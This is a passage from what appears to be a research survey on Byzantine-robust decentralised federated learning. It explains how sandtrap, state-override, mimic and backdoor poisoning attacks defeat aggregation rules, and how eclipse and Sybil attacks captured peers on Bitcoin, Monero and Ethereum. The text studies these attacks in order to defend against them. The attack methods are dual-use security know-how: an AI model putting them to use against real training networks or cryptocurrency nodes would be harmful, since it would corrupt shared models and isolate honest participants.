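In the earlier example of a state-override attack, the client's own value was 3.9, its honest neighbour sent 5 and the attacker sent −5.9, which brought the plain average to the attacker's target of 1. With τ = 1 and weights of one third, clipping reduces the neighbours' differences from the client's value to +1 and −1. These cancel, so the client stays at 3.9, avoiding the attacker's target but gaining nothing from its honest neighbour.

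Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, turned this weakness into an attack called the sandtrap. The attacker sends one victim a model that cancels its honest neighbours' contributions, so the victim in effect trains alone. The attacker sends everyone else a model that leaves out the victim's contribution. The paper also extended the state-override attack to a whole network. In this version, the attacker sends each neighbour a different model so that all the honest clients end up at the same target.

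The radius is hard to set. A large one gives attackers more influence, and a small one slows agreement among honest clients. The designers of self-centred clipping derived an ideal value:

τ_i = √( (1/δ_i) · Σ_{honest j} W_ij · ‖w_i − w_j‖² )

where δ_i is the total weight of the client's Byzantine neighbours. No client can calculate this, because it would need to know which neighbours are Byzantine. Even the ideal radius leaves room for a sandtrap. Suppose a client has one attacker and three honest neighbours, all with equal weight, and the honest models each lie at a distance of 1 from its own, in directions at right angles to one another. The ideal radius is √3, or about 1.73. The three honest differences also add up to a vector of length √3, so the attacker can cancel them exactly.

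Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks on MNIST with nine clients, one of them Byzantine, and divided the digits among the clients by class. They used two graphs, a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join up) and a dumbbell (two tight groups with a weaker connection between them). The table gives average accuracy after 300 epochs, in per cent.

| Graph and radius | No attack | State override | Sandtrap, victim | Sandtrap, other clients |
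|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, ideal | 83.9 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 62.1 |
| Torus, constant (τ = 1) | 87.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 49.4 |
| Dumbbell, ideal | 62.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.3 |
| Dumbbell, constant (τ = 1) | 80.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 35.3 |

The state-override attack aimed to set every parameter of the clients' models to zero, which leaves a model no better than guessing. All the clients had reached this state by about halfway through training. Clipping limits each step but not the total distance, so an attacker that pushes in the same direction every round can eventually reach its target.

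The sandtrap was meant to deprive the other clients of only the victim's contribution, but their accuracy fell by between 19 and 46 percentage points, probably more than the loss of one client's digits would explain. The conditions also favoured the attacker, which saw all the messages in the network, knew all the weights, and kept its place on a small, fixed graph.

### BALANCE's shrinking limit

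BALANCE, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, rejects distant models instead of clipping them. In round *t* of *T*, client *i* accepts neighbour *j*'s model only if

‖w_i − w_j‖ ≤ γ · exp(−κ · t/T) · ‖w_i‖

The parameter γ sets the initial limit as a fraction of the length of the client's own model, and κ sets how fast the limit shrinks. Honest models should grow more alike during training, so a distance that is normal early on becomes suspicious later. The client averages the models it has accepted and mixes the result with its own:

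w_i(new) = α · w_i + (1 − α) · (average of accepted models)

Fang and colleagues used γ = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5. Suppose a model has one parameter, the client's value is 10, and its neighbours send 10.5, 12 and 6.

| Stage of training | Largest distance allowed | Accepted values | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 10.5 and 12 | 10.63 |
| Halfway | 1.82 | 10.5 | 10.25 |
| End | 1.10 | 10.5 | 10.25 |

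If no model is close enough, the published formula divides by zero, so a working version has to keep the client's own model for that round.

At these settings, the neighbours together can move the client's model by at most 15% of its length in the first round, 9% halfway through and 5.5% in the last. These limits hold however many neighbours are malicious, and the client doesn't have to estimate that number.

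The default test had 20 clients, four of them malicious, and each client had ten neighbours. Fang and colleagues report results for the worst-off honest client, because an average can hide one ruined model. The table shows some of these results for Fashion-MNIST, in per cent. The Trim attack targets rules that discard extreme values. The adaptive attacker knew BALANCE's rule and made small changes to honest models.

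| Rule | Error, no attack | Error, Trim attack | Error, adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Median | 26 | 74 | 69 | 100 |
| Krum | 26 | 48 | 42 | 3 |
| UBAR | 21 | 22 | 23 | 3 |
| Self-centred clipping | 20 | 89 | 52 | 100 |
| BALANCE | 16 | 17 | 17 | 2 |

On MNIST, the worst client's error under BALANCE never exceeded 11% in the default tests, compared with 29% for clients that trained alone. UBAR, which filters neighbours by distance and then by loss, came close to BALANCE but had a 90% error rate under one form of data poisoning. Fang and colleagues also report that BALANCE withstood the adaptive attack when 80% of clients were malicious.

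The figures for clipping may be misleading. Fang and colleagues describe clipping as limiting the length of the received model, but the original rule limits the distance between the received model and the client's own. If they implemented it as described, an attacker could return the client's own model with every sign reversed, and the rule would leave it unchanged.

They also prove that each honest client's model ends up near a good solution. The remaining error includes a term proportional to γ(1 − α), which disappears at α = 1, when the client ignores its neighbours. The proof therefore limits the harm neighbours can do but doesn't show that they help. It also assumes that all clients' data have the same distribution, in which case a client could approach the same solution alone.

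BALANCE did much worse in Gabrielli and Tolomei's 2026 retest, where well-placed attackers planted backdoors that succeeded most of the time. The proof also assumes that honest clients can still reach one another after the malicious ones are removed. On a ring, two attackers that aren't next to each other break this assumption.

### When most neighbours are Byzantine

In *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (2024), Sun, Liu and colleagues designed DFL-Dual for clients that have more Byzantine neighbours than honest ones. For every pair of models in its neighbourhood, including its own, a client first measures the distance between their parameters and the distance between the data they appear to come from. To estimate the data, it searches for artificial inputs that would have produced each neighbour's latest change in parameters.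 It compares these artificial datasets by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match another, and adds the result to the parameter distance.

For each neighbour, the client splits everyone else into two groups by their distance from that neighbour and keeps the group whose models have the higher average cosine similarity to the client's own. It then calculates the neighbour's divergence rate by adding up the neighbour's distances to the kept group and dividing the total by the equivalent total for the client. Once it has these rates, the client splits the whole neighbourhood into two groups by divergence rate, again keeps the group more similar to itself, and averages only those models.

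Suppose a client has one honest neighbour with a divergence rate of 1.2 and four Byzantine ones with rates between 2.8 and 3.1. The client's own rate is always 1. The split puts the client and its honest neighbour in one group and the attackers in the other. If the first group has an average similarity of 0.95 and the second 0.4, the client ignores the attackers, even though they are the majority.

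The tests used ten clients, six of them Byzantine by default, with strongly non-IID data. Under an attack that enlarges poisoned updates, a backdoor succeeded 0.5% of the time on MNIST and 4.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% and 79.1% under plain averaging. The success rate stayed low with eight Byzantine clients, as long as the two honest clients were linked. Removing the cosine similarity test let the MNIST backdoor succeed 95.2% of the time, and removing the artificial data let a subtler attack succeed 95.8% of the time.

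DFL-Dual has the same practical problem as SybilWall, because reconstructing a neighbour's data requires the neighbour's starting model, which the neighbour doesn't send and could lie about. The reconstruction also adapts a known method for stealing training data. Sun and colleagues say their version protects privacy because the artificial images are unrecognisable, but looking at sample images is a weak test of what an attacker could extract.

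### How many Byzantine neighbours a rule can tolerate

A rule's breakdown point is the level of Byzantine participation beyond which its guarantee fails. In *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) calculated an upper bound on the breakdown point of any rule. They require one exchange of models to bring the honest clients closer, on average, to the mean of their starting models. Clients that never communicate keep their starting models, so they don't meet this requirement.

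Let *b* be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest client has, and let μ measure how well the honest clients are connected to one another. A rule can meet the requirement on every graph with these values only if

b < μ / 2

The measure μ is the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row and one column for each honest client. Each diagonal entry is the number of honest neighbours that client has. Every other entry is −1 if the two clients are linked and 0 if they are not. The value of μ is zero if the honest clients fall into separate groups, and it rises as the clients become harder to split apart.

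| Honest clients | Links among them | μ | Most Byzantine neighbours per client allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ring | 0.1 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 × 5 torus | 1.4 | 0 |
| 26 | Two fully linked groups of 13, with eight links from each client to the other group | 16 | 7 |
| 20 | Fully linked | 20 | 9 |

The proof uses three groups of equal size, two honest and one Byzantine, in which every client has the same number of links to each of the other groups. Suppose the first group's models have the value 0 and the second group's have the value 2, so the honest mean is 1. The Byzantine group sends −2 to the first group. A client in the first group then receives 2 from one group and −2 from the other, and cannot tell which is honest. Raising its own value moves it towards the honest mean only if the second group is the honest one. The Byzantine clients can put the second group in the same position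 by sending it 4.

Some graphs with μ ≤ 2*b* may tolerate more attackers than the bound allows, but a guarantee based only on *b* and μ cannot cover them.

Gaucher and colleagues also designed a clipping rule, CG+, that comes within one or two units of this limit, measured in μ. The client chooses the number *b* of Byzantine neighbours it wants to withstand, which could come from GRANITE's threshold. It then sets its radius to the (b + 1)th largest distance between its own model and a neighbour's. If the distances are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 6 and 40 and *b* is 2, the radius is 1.5, and the two distant models count as if they were 1.5 away. If *b* were 1, the radius would be 6.

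Clipping has a better guarantee here than dropping the *b* most distant models. At μ = 16, Gaucher and colleagues' proof covers six Byzantine neighbours per client for CG+ but only one for the dropping rule. They tested both rules on MNIST with the 26 honest clients in the table, each with six Byzantine neighbours. Under an attack that pushed the two halves of the network apart, clients using CG+ learned but those that dropped models did not. ClippedGossip with a rule-of-thumb radius did about as well as CG+, so Raynal and colleagues' results don't show that clipping fails on every graph.

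BALANCE and DFL-Dual both worked in tests with 80% malicious clients. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the tests covered particular attacks and the bound concerns the worst possible one. A client can also protect itself by rejecting every neighbour, but that doesn't bring it any closer to the other honest clients.

### Why the network-wide share can mislead

The bound depends on the share of attackers among each client's neighbours, not on the total number of attackers. In a network of 100 clients, five attackers are 5% of the clients. If all five link to the same victim and it has eight neighbours, they make up 63% of its neighbourhood, and a median over that neighbourhood is no longer safe.

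This can also happen by chance. On a fixed random graph with ten neighbours per client and 30% attackers, about three of the 70 honest clients would have a malicious majority throughout training. These clients then pass their poisoned models to their honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues suggest that future work might treat an honest client with too many Byzantine neighbours as Byzantine itself when assessing whether the rest of the network is safe. Each such client would then count towards the number of Byzantine neighbours that its own neighbours can tolerate.

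### The case that a server is always safer

Raynal and colleagues argue from their attacks that decentralised learning is less robust than federated learning with a server, whatever the graph or aggregation rule. In server-based learning, a participant submits one update and sees only the combined result, which is the same for everyone. Without a server, a participant sees its neighbours' individual models and can send each neighbour a different model. An attacker can use the models it sees to calculate what it has to cancel, then send a model aimed at a particular victim. Raynal and colleagues add that designers can narrow the gap only by restricting the graph and giving up efficiency.

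Gaucher and colleagues' bound supports this in the important case of a fully linked network, where it requires Byzantine clients to make up less than a third of the total. A server that takes a median can in principle tolerate nearly half. The limits differ because attackers in the network can send different things to different clients, as in the example with three groups.

Fang and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They tested an attack called Dissensus, in which attackers send different models to different neighbours to drive honest clients' models apart. The worst client's error on MNIST was 10% under BALANCE, the same as without an attack, and 91% under their version of clipping. This evidence is only indirect, because they did not test the state-override or sandtrap attacks. The word "always" is also justified only if the server is honest, since a hacked server can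 send any model to every client, whereas a Byzantine client reaches only its neighbours directly. The argument is convincing about malicious participants, but it doesn't settle which system is safer overall.

### The user isolation attack

In 2026, Li and colleagues (not the group that designed TPFed) presented the user isolation attack, which is meant to get past defences based on distance and similarity. The attacker trains a graph neural network, a model that works on networks of related items, to learn how its neighbours' models resemble one another. It then generates updates that distort these relationships but stay within the limits that honest clients apply. The attacker is assumed to know these limits.

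According to the paper's summary, the attack reduced test accuracy by 49.5%. In the results, however, this figure is the difference in accuracy between this attack and a rival attack on SVHN, not a fall from unattacked training. Li and colleagues don't say whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. If accuracy were 80% under the rival attack, it would be about 40% under the new one if the difference is relative, or 30.5% if it is in percentage points.

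With 40 honest clients, the attack raised average training loss on CIFAR-10 from 3 to 5 when there were five attackers and to 13 when there were ten. It worked better on a ring than on a grid, where each client had more honest neighbours to dilute the poisoned updates. With 100 honest clients and 20 attackers on a ring, its advantage over the same rival attack was only 17.9%.

The claim that the attack evaded defences has much weaker support. Li and colleagues found that its updates resembled honest ones more closely than those of two rival attacks did, but they report no experiment in which clients applied a defence. Their formula also caps cosine similarity, which would help against a rule such as FoolsGold that looks for updates that are too alike, but would not keep an update close to honest ones.

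### When the filter favours an imitator

A client that chooses neighbours by similarity and then filters them by distance applies much the same test twice, so an imitator will probably pass both times. Choosing neighbours at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the distance filter still selects among them by similarity.

BALANCE can increase an imitator's influence. Suppose a client has five neighbours, one of them an imitator, and divides half of the total weight equally among the models it accepts. If it accepts all five, the imitator gets 10% of the weight, compared with 17% under plain averaging. If the filter rejects three honest neighbours because their data differ, the imitator's share rises to 25%, and if it rejects all four, to 50%. In the simplified calculation used earlier for SAND, four merges at 50% would move the client's model 94% of the way to the backdoored model, further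 than ten merges at 17%.

Clipping is safer in this respect because it does not change the aggregation weights. Honest neighbours with different data still contribute, although the client reduces their differences from its own model, and the imitator gets no more than its ordinary share. DFL-Dual is more exposed because an imitator raises the average similarity of whichever group it joins. If the final group contains only the imitator and the victim, the imitator supplies half of the average. Systems that select dissimilar neighbours, such as DissDL, have the opposite problem, since BALANCE might reject many of the neighbours they choose.

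Jeter and colleagues tested SAND only against DAC and random gossip, and neither Fang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested it. The adaptive attack on DFL-Dual kept malicious models close to the average of all the honest models, which can be far from any one victim's model when data are non-IID. Gaucher and colleagues came closer to SAND by building each malicious model around the recipient's own parameters, so that the recipient would be less likely to clip it. CG+, ClippedGossip and the dropping rule all withstood two standard attacks adapted in this way, but both attacks aimed to stop the models from learning, not to plant a backdoor.

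## Can a client tell a harmful neighbour from one that is merely different?

Checks and filters reject models that look wrong, but an honest client with unusual data may also send one. A clinic that treats rare diseases, for example, will train a model unlike its neighbours'. If a client can't tell the clinic from an attacker, it must either accept some attacks or lose the clinic's knowledge. Credentials and random selection depend much less on telling the two apart, because neither involves judging the model.

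### The argument that passing a test forces an attacker to help

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't pass a good test without becoming useful. TPFed clients test their neighbours' predictions on reference images. To stop neighbours from memorising the answers, each client alters the images at random in each round, for example by cropping them or adding noise. Li and colleagues reason that a neighbour that still answers correctly must have a good model, so its contribution is equivalent to an honest neighbour's.

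Clients also give more weight to neighbours that do well on the test:

w_final = V · w · exp(−λ · L)

Here V is 1 if the neighbour passes the similarity check and 0 if it fails, w is its selection weight, L is its loss on the reference data, and λ sets how strongly the loss reduces that weight. At λ = 2, a neighbour with a loss of 0.2 keeps 67% of its selection weight, while one whose model guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3 and keeps 1%. Sybils can vote a bad model into the list of candidates, but their votes can't give it much influence.

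The argument is convincing when the attacker wants to lower ordinary accuracy and the test resembles the client's real task. It is especially strong in TPFed, where a client learns only from the predictions it has tested.

Testing a neighbour's predictions is a weaker defence in systems that average parameters, because a model can pass every such test and still ruin the average. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by one number, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second number. The network adds the two results. If the victim's units use the numbers (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the network's output always equals its input. An attacker can swap the two units and send a model that makes identical predictions. But averaging the two models turns all four numbers into zero, so the new model outputs zero for every input. A client can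 prevent this by testing the average before adopting it.

### Backdoors and clean tests

A backdoor attacker can pass the test by supplying useful knowledge while planting the backdoor. The client can't infer from correct answers on images without the trigger how the neighbour's model will classify images that contain it, and random cropping or noise is unlikely to reproduce a trigger that the client doesn't know. TPFed has some protection because its clients never receive the neighbour's parameters, but Li and colleagues did not test it against a backdoor.

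*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* provides evidence that a model's accuracy on clean data does not reveal a backdoor. In its experiments on attackers' positions, the backdoor was highly successful once honest clients' models reached about 97% accuracy on clean images. The paper also reports that backdoor success rose with clean accuracy in the later stages of training, so a client that waited for higher accuracy would have ended up with a stronger backdoor.

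These figures describe the honest clients' models after averaging, whereas a client would test the models that the attackers sent. The attackers put the trigger in half of their training images and multiplied their changes by ten, which might have made those models perform badly enough to fail the test. A CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper is therefore better evidence. One of its 30 clients was an attacker, which did not multiply its changes and poisoned only 0.5% of its data, or about eight images if the clients shared the 50,000 training images equally. The backdoor still succeeded when the clients had no defence, and a model trained on so few poisoned images would very probably have passed a test on clean data.

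The paper also reports tests of several defences on handwritten digits, with six attackers among 60 clients. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest. Clipping limits the length of each update.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 100% | Slower |
| Clipping all updates at 0.5 or 1 | Close to 100% | Some loss of accuracy |
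| Clipping all updates at 0.25 | 40% | Large loss of accuracy |
| Clipping neighbours' updates at 0.1 and the client's own at 1 | 0% | 96% accuracy after 200 rounds |

The last defence also reduced backdoor success to zero when clients' data were moderately non-IID, although the clients learned more slowly. This result doesn't show that clients can recognise an attacker, because the defence limits all neighbours equally. Finding the right limits took trial and error, and on CIFAR-10 the clients had to train without clipping for about 50 rounds, until their models were similar enough to improve together. The paper leaves attackers that adapt to the defence for future work.

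### Why a liar can pass for an honest client

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no training method can always tell a Byzantine client from an honest one with unusual data. The theorem concerns a server that trains one common model. Let f_i(x) be client *i*'s loss at model parameters x, G the set of honest clients, and f the average of f_i over G, with minimum f\*.

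The theorem states that for any optimisation algorithm ALG, there are *n* functions f_1, …, f_n, of which at least (1 − δ)n belong to honest clients. The honest clients' functions are 1-smooth and μ-strongly convex, and satisfy

E_{i∼G} ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

but the algorithm's output has an error of at least

E[f(ALG(f_1, …, f_n)) − f\*] ≥ Ω(δζ² / μ)

E‖∇f(ALG(f_1, …, f_n))‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²)

Here, δ is the largest share of clients that may be Byzantine, and ζ² limits how much the honest clients' gradients differ from their average. The two conditions on the functions mean that each honest client's loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature between μ and 1. Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of". The unavoidable error therefore grows in proportion to both δ and ζ², and training for longer doesn't reduce it.

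The proof compares two situations that look identical to the algorithm. Suppose ten clients are training a model with one parameter. Eight have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and two have the loss x²/2 − 10x, which is lowest at 10. If all ten are honest, the best common value is 2. But the two unusual clients may be attackers that only behave as if they had such data, in which case the best value for the honest clients is 0. The algorithm receives the same ten functions either way, so it has to give the same answer. The safest answer is 1, which exceeds the lowest possible average loss by 0.5 in both situations. In general, this construction gives a smallest possible error of δζ²/(8μ). (The paper prints 4 instead of 8, which doesn't affect the theorem.)

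The theorem describes a worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues also show when a network can avoid it. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest clients' gradients all shrink towards zero as training succeeds. An attacker that keeps pushing in another direction then stands out. Their condition for this is

E_{j∼G} ‖∇f_j(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ B² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

where B² must be small enough for the share of attackers. They believe that most real systems meet this type of condition. A large network could probably learn to recognise photographs both the right way up and upside down, for example. No model can fit two clients that need different answers to the same input, however, as happens under concept shift.

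This solution gives little assurance against backdoors, because a model large enough to fit all the honest clients' data may also have the capacity to learn a trigger, which need not conflict with those data. Karimireddy and colleagues limit their results to overall accuracy and describe backdoors as an open problem.

### Honest clients that filters reject

Karimireddy and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when robust rules treat differences between clients as attacks. They trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, none of them malicious, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had the same mix of digits, all the rules reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the clients' data differed, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points with Krum and by 17 with the median, because the models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

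In a second experiment, on balanced data, five of 25 clients carried out a mimic attack by copying one honest client's updates exactly. A rule that filters updates by their content can't reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The attack gives that client's data too much weight relative to everyone else's. The table gives accuracy on non-IID data, in per cent.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
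|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing divides the updates into random pairs and averages each pair before applying the aggregation rule. The averages resemble one another more than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to ignore the same honest clients every time. But one attacker contaminates the average of its whole pair. A client with five neighbours would have two pairs and one update left over, so two attackers could contaminate two of the rule's three inputs. Centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from an initial guess of the average, did well even without bucketing. This supports limiting unusual updates rather than discarding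 them.

Tests of attack detectors also suggest that false rejection can be common. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) compares detectors that run on a server. With no malicious clients, detection accuracy was 0.57 for FLAME, which groups updates by similarity, and 0.65 for FLDetector, which compares updates with predictions based on each client's history. If detection accuracy means the share of clients classified correctly, the detectors wrongly flagged 43% and 35% of honest clients. FLDetector scored between 0.94 and 0.96 when 10% to 40% of clients were attackers, so a test that always included attackers would not have revealed this problem.

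These figures cover all honest clients, not just those with rare data. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) studied backdoors that respond to unusual inputs instead of an added trigger. It found that defences strict enough to stop some of these attacks also excluded honest clients with diverse data, but that finding doesn't include a rejection rate for such clients. In the hospital experiment with FoolsGold, independent noise made Sybils look more varied than the honest hospitals, which eventually lost all their weight.

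Wrongly rejecting a harmless client does more damage when no other client has similar data. If a shared model loses one of many clients with ordinary data, the others can supply much the same knowledge, but none can supply the missing cases if it loses the only clinic that treats a rare disease.

### When each client wants a personal model

The lower bound applies to error measured against the average loss of all honest clients. A client training a personal model needs to minimise only its own loss, which makes the problem easier. In the ten-client example, the best value for an ordinary client is 0 whether or not the two unusual clients are honest, so it can safely ignore them. If those two are honest, their best value is 10 and they can work with each other.

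Xiao and colleagues use this kind of objective in SAGE. They define a good peer as one that is compatible with the receiving client, even if it doesn't improve accuracy for everyone. The client measures compatibility on examples it has kept out of training. It needs to know only whether the neighbour's model helps, not whether the neighbour is malicious.

The measurement is still uncertain when the client has little data. If a model is right 85% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 examples will typically vary by about 3.6 percentage points. An attacker that lowers the client's accuracy by a point or two could go unnoticed. A client with rare data also has few suitable partners, so it loses more from each one it wrongly rejects.

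Backdoors remain a problem with personal models. A client's own examples are no more likely than a public test set to contain the trigger. An imitator that starts from the client's own model may also be the most compatible peer available.

### Comparing notes with other neighbours

A client may be able to find a trigger by searching the neighbour's model for one. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARGUS that does this. For each class, the client looks for a small patch that makes the neighbour's model predict that class when added to an image. If a patch works often enough, the client flags the model. The client needs at most one test image per class.

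The search often flags honest neighbours. A model trained mostly on pictures of dogs already tends to predict "dog", so a meaningless patch may be enough to trigger that prediction. Biswas and colleagues found that rejecting every flagged model stopped the backdoor but severely reduced accuracy when clients' data were very different.

In ARGUS, the client therefore compares its patch with those found by the sender's other neighbours. If the model contains a real backdoor, their searches should lead to similar patches. If it doesn't, the patches should look random, because each client searched with different data. The client rejects the model only if a minimum number of other neighbours found a patch similar enough to its own. To set the similarity threshold, Biswas and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of random patches. For CIFAR-10, this gave a threshold of about 0.42, where identical patches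 score 1.

In the reported experiments, ARGUS reduced backdoor success from over 70% to below 7% in all settings. Its accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities. The advantage over other defences grew as clients' data differed more. This is the best evidence here that clients can sometimes separate harmful models from unusual ones, and it concerns backdoors, where ordinary tests are weakest.

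The method assumes that all the attackers use the same small patch and target answer, that every client has enough honest neighbours to confirm a finding, and that the sender's neighbours are examining the same model. An attacker could violate the last assumption by sending a backdoored model to a single victim and clean models to everyone else. The others would find nothing suspicious, so the victim would accept a model that it had correctly flagged. Neighbours could prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they received.

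Even a consistent patch doesn't prove bad intent. Suppose a hospital's scanner prints a small mark on images from its cancer ward. An honest model might learn to associate the mark with cancer, and several neighbours might recover the mark from the model. They would have good reason to reject the model, since it would misdiagnose healthy patients whose scans carried the mark. But they could not tell whether the hospital had planted the association.

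### An experiment that would settle the matter

Each of the existing experiments covers part of the question. The SAND tests covered only two selection rules, and the adaptive attack on BALANCE did not imitate a particular victim. The ARGUS results cover backdoors on non-IID data, but not attackers competing to be selected as neighbours under different selection rules.

A decisive experiment would test adaptive imitators with backdoors against every selection rule on the same non-IID data. The rules should include random choice, DAC, PENS, a distance filter, a TPFed-style check and selection by dissimilarity. The honest clients should include a known minority with rare data. Each attacker would know the rule it faced and add as much of the backdoor as it could while still being selected. The experiment would also need the control missing from the SAND tests, an attacker that trains the same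 way without imitating anyone.

For each rule, the researchers would record how often the victim selected the imitator, the control attacker and honest minority clients with useful models. They would also measure backdoor success and repeat the runs without attackers to count false rejections. Rules with an adjustable threshold need a common standard, such as accepting 90% of the honest minority clients. A rule that met that standard and still rejected the imitator in nearly every round would be distinguishing harmful clients from merely different ones. If it accepted the imitator about as often as the minority clients, it would be failing to make that distinction, even if it had performed well against random noise.

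## How strong an attacker should these systems expect?

So far, researchers have mostly picked the number of attackers to test these defences against. Belal and colleagues made 10% or 30% of their clients Byzantine when they tested GRANITE. For their tests of Hopper, Mukam and colleagues assumed that puzzles or rate limits rule out Sybils, and that no client joins or leaves once the network has started. Clients in open payment and file-sharing networks also have to find peers among strangers. Those networks have run long enough for researchers to measure real attackers on them, as well as try out attacks themselves.

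### Surrounding a Bitcoin node

*Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) showed that someone with enough internet addresses could take over every connection to and from a chosen Bitcoin node. A node kept one table of peers it had connected to and another of peers it had only heard about. The attacker filled the first table by connecting to the victim from its own addresses, and the second by sending the victim long lists of useless addresses. It then waited for the victim to restart and choose its eight outgoing connections from the two tables, which were likely to lead to the attacker. The attacker also took all the victim's incoming connections.

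An attacker with 4,600 addresses had more than an 85% chance of success even in the conditions least favourable to the attack, and 400 addresses were enough against the researchers' own live nodes. Bitcoin's developers soon adopted three of the proposed countermeasures. They stopped nodes from favouring recently seen addresses, made the address tables four times as large, and gave each address a fixed place in a table so that sending it repeatedly gained nothing. These changes raise the number of addresses an attacker needs, but anyone can still join the network.

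### Newer eclipse attacks

The attack on Bitcoin required the attacker to connect to the victim, which is impossible if a home router or firewall blocks incoming connections. *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this on Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency where about 81% of the nodes observed were unreachable from outside.

Their attacker needs 1,020 addresses and never contacts the victim. It connects from 1,000 of them to all the reachable nodes it can find, until its addresses fill up to 98.8% of each node's list of verified peers. Once a minute, the victim asks each of its 12 neighbours for up to 250 entries from that list, so it can take in 3,000 malicious entries a minute. Its list of unverified candidates holds only 5,000, so two minutes can be enough to push out every honest candidate.

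A Monero node drops one outgoing connection on its own about every 101 seconds and picks a replacement from its lists, so all 12 connections can turn over in about 20 minutes. In an emulated network of 1,200 nodes, the attacker held all 12 of the victim's outgoing connections within 27 minutes. New nodes are easier to capture because they get their first candidate peers from a few built-in seed nodes. On Monero's main network, Shi and colleagues surrounded new nodes of their own within eight seconds.

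This complicates the advice to change neighbours often, because once an attacker has filled the candidate list, each change may replace an honest neighbour with a malicious one.

An attacker can also make honest peers unavailable. *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on Ethereum, whose nodes accept 34 incoming connections by default. Of the more than 2,000 public nodes the researchers scanned, over 80% had ten or fewer incoming connection slots free. Filling those slots first raised the attacker's success rate at redirecting a victim's outgoing connections from 45% to 95%. The attacker also got its nodes into Ethereum's official list of peers, using only 28 addresses over 100 days. The researchers tested the attack on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, and only took measurements on the main network.

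A learning system that limits each client to eight links would create the same shortage. An attacker could take the free places and leave a newcomer with few or no honest clients to connect to. Werthenbach and Pouwelse excluded the case of no honest neighbours by assuming that every client has at least one.

### A Sybil operator on Monero

All these attackers were researchers, but Kopyciok, Schmid and Victor (2025), in *Friend or Foe?*, looked for attackers already active on Monero. They recorded the traffic of unmodified nodes in five cities over two days in June 2025. Of the 13,050 peers the nodes connected to, 1,877 behaved in ways that the standard software would not. At least 1,582 of those appeared to belong to one operator. These peers had addresses in seven blocks of up to 254 usable addresses each, all in the same hosting network, and filled six of the blocks.

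The operator had made little effort to disguise its Sybils. The peer lists sent by 553 of them covered exactly the same address blocks, which were the operator's own. Kopyciok and colleagues suspect that a small number of real machines served all the addresses.

| Measure | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Peers that the test nodes connected with | 12.1% |
| Entries in the peer lists they received, on average | 16.2% |
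| Their outgoing connections | 6.7% |
| Their incoming connections | 0.9% |

By advertising its own addresses, the operator got a larger share of the lists than of the peers. But its share of outgoing connections was less than half its share of the lists, probably because Monero nodes prefer neighbours from different parts of the address space and the operator had only seven blocks of addresses. Each test node had 12 outgoing connections, and the operator held about 0.8 of them on average, or 0.8 attack edges per honest client in Werthenbach and Pouwelse's terms. Several aggregation rules resisted their attack at one edge per client, but most failed at four.

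Kopyciok and colleagues saw no successful eclipse and think the operator was monitoring the network, not trying to isolate particular nodes. The operator had more addresses than the 1,020 in the Monero eclipse attack, but that attack assumes 1,000 separate address blocks. The number of separate address blocks may be a better measure of an attacker's strength than the number of identities.

The Monero community's ban list covers this operator completely, but 734 of the 1,877 unusual addresses were not on it. An operator can also rent new addresses. Two days of traffic can't show how the numbers change over time, and unusual behaviour doesn't prove bad intent.

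An attacker may also learn much of a network's structure. Kopyciok and colleagues describe earlier research in which researchers used timestamps in Monero's peer lists to find about 98% of the connections between nodes that they looked for. Monero's developers then removed the timestamps. Gabrielli and Tolomei's assumption that an attacker knows the whole graph is therefore plausible, at least for a system that hasn't tried to hide it.

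### How open training runs admit and check participants

Several groups have trained large language models over the internet on other people's hardware, so they had to decide how far to trust strangers with a shared model. These runs are not federated learning, because participants work on public text assigned by the system, and nobody needs neighbours with similar data.

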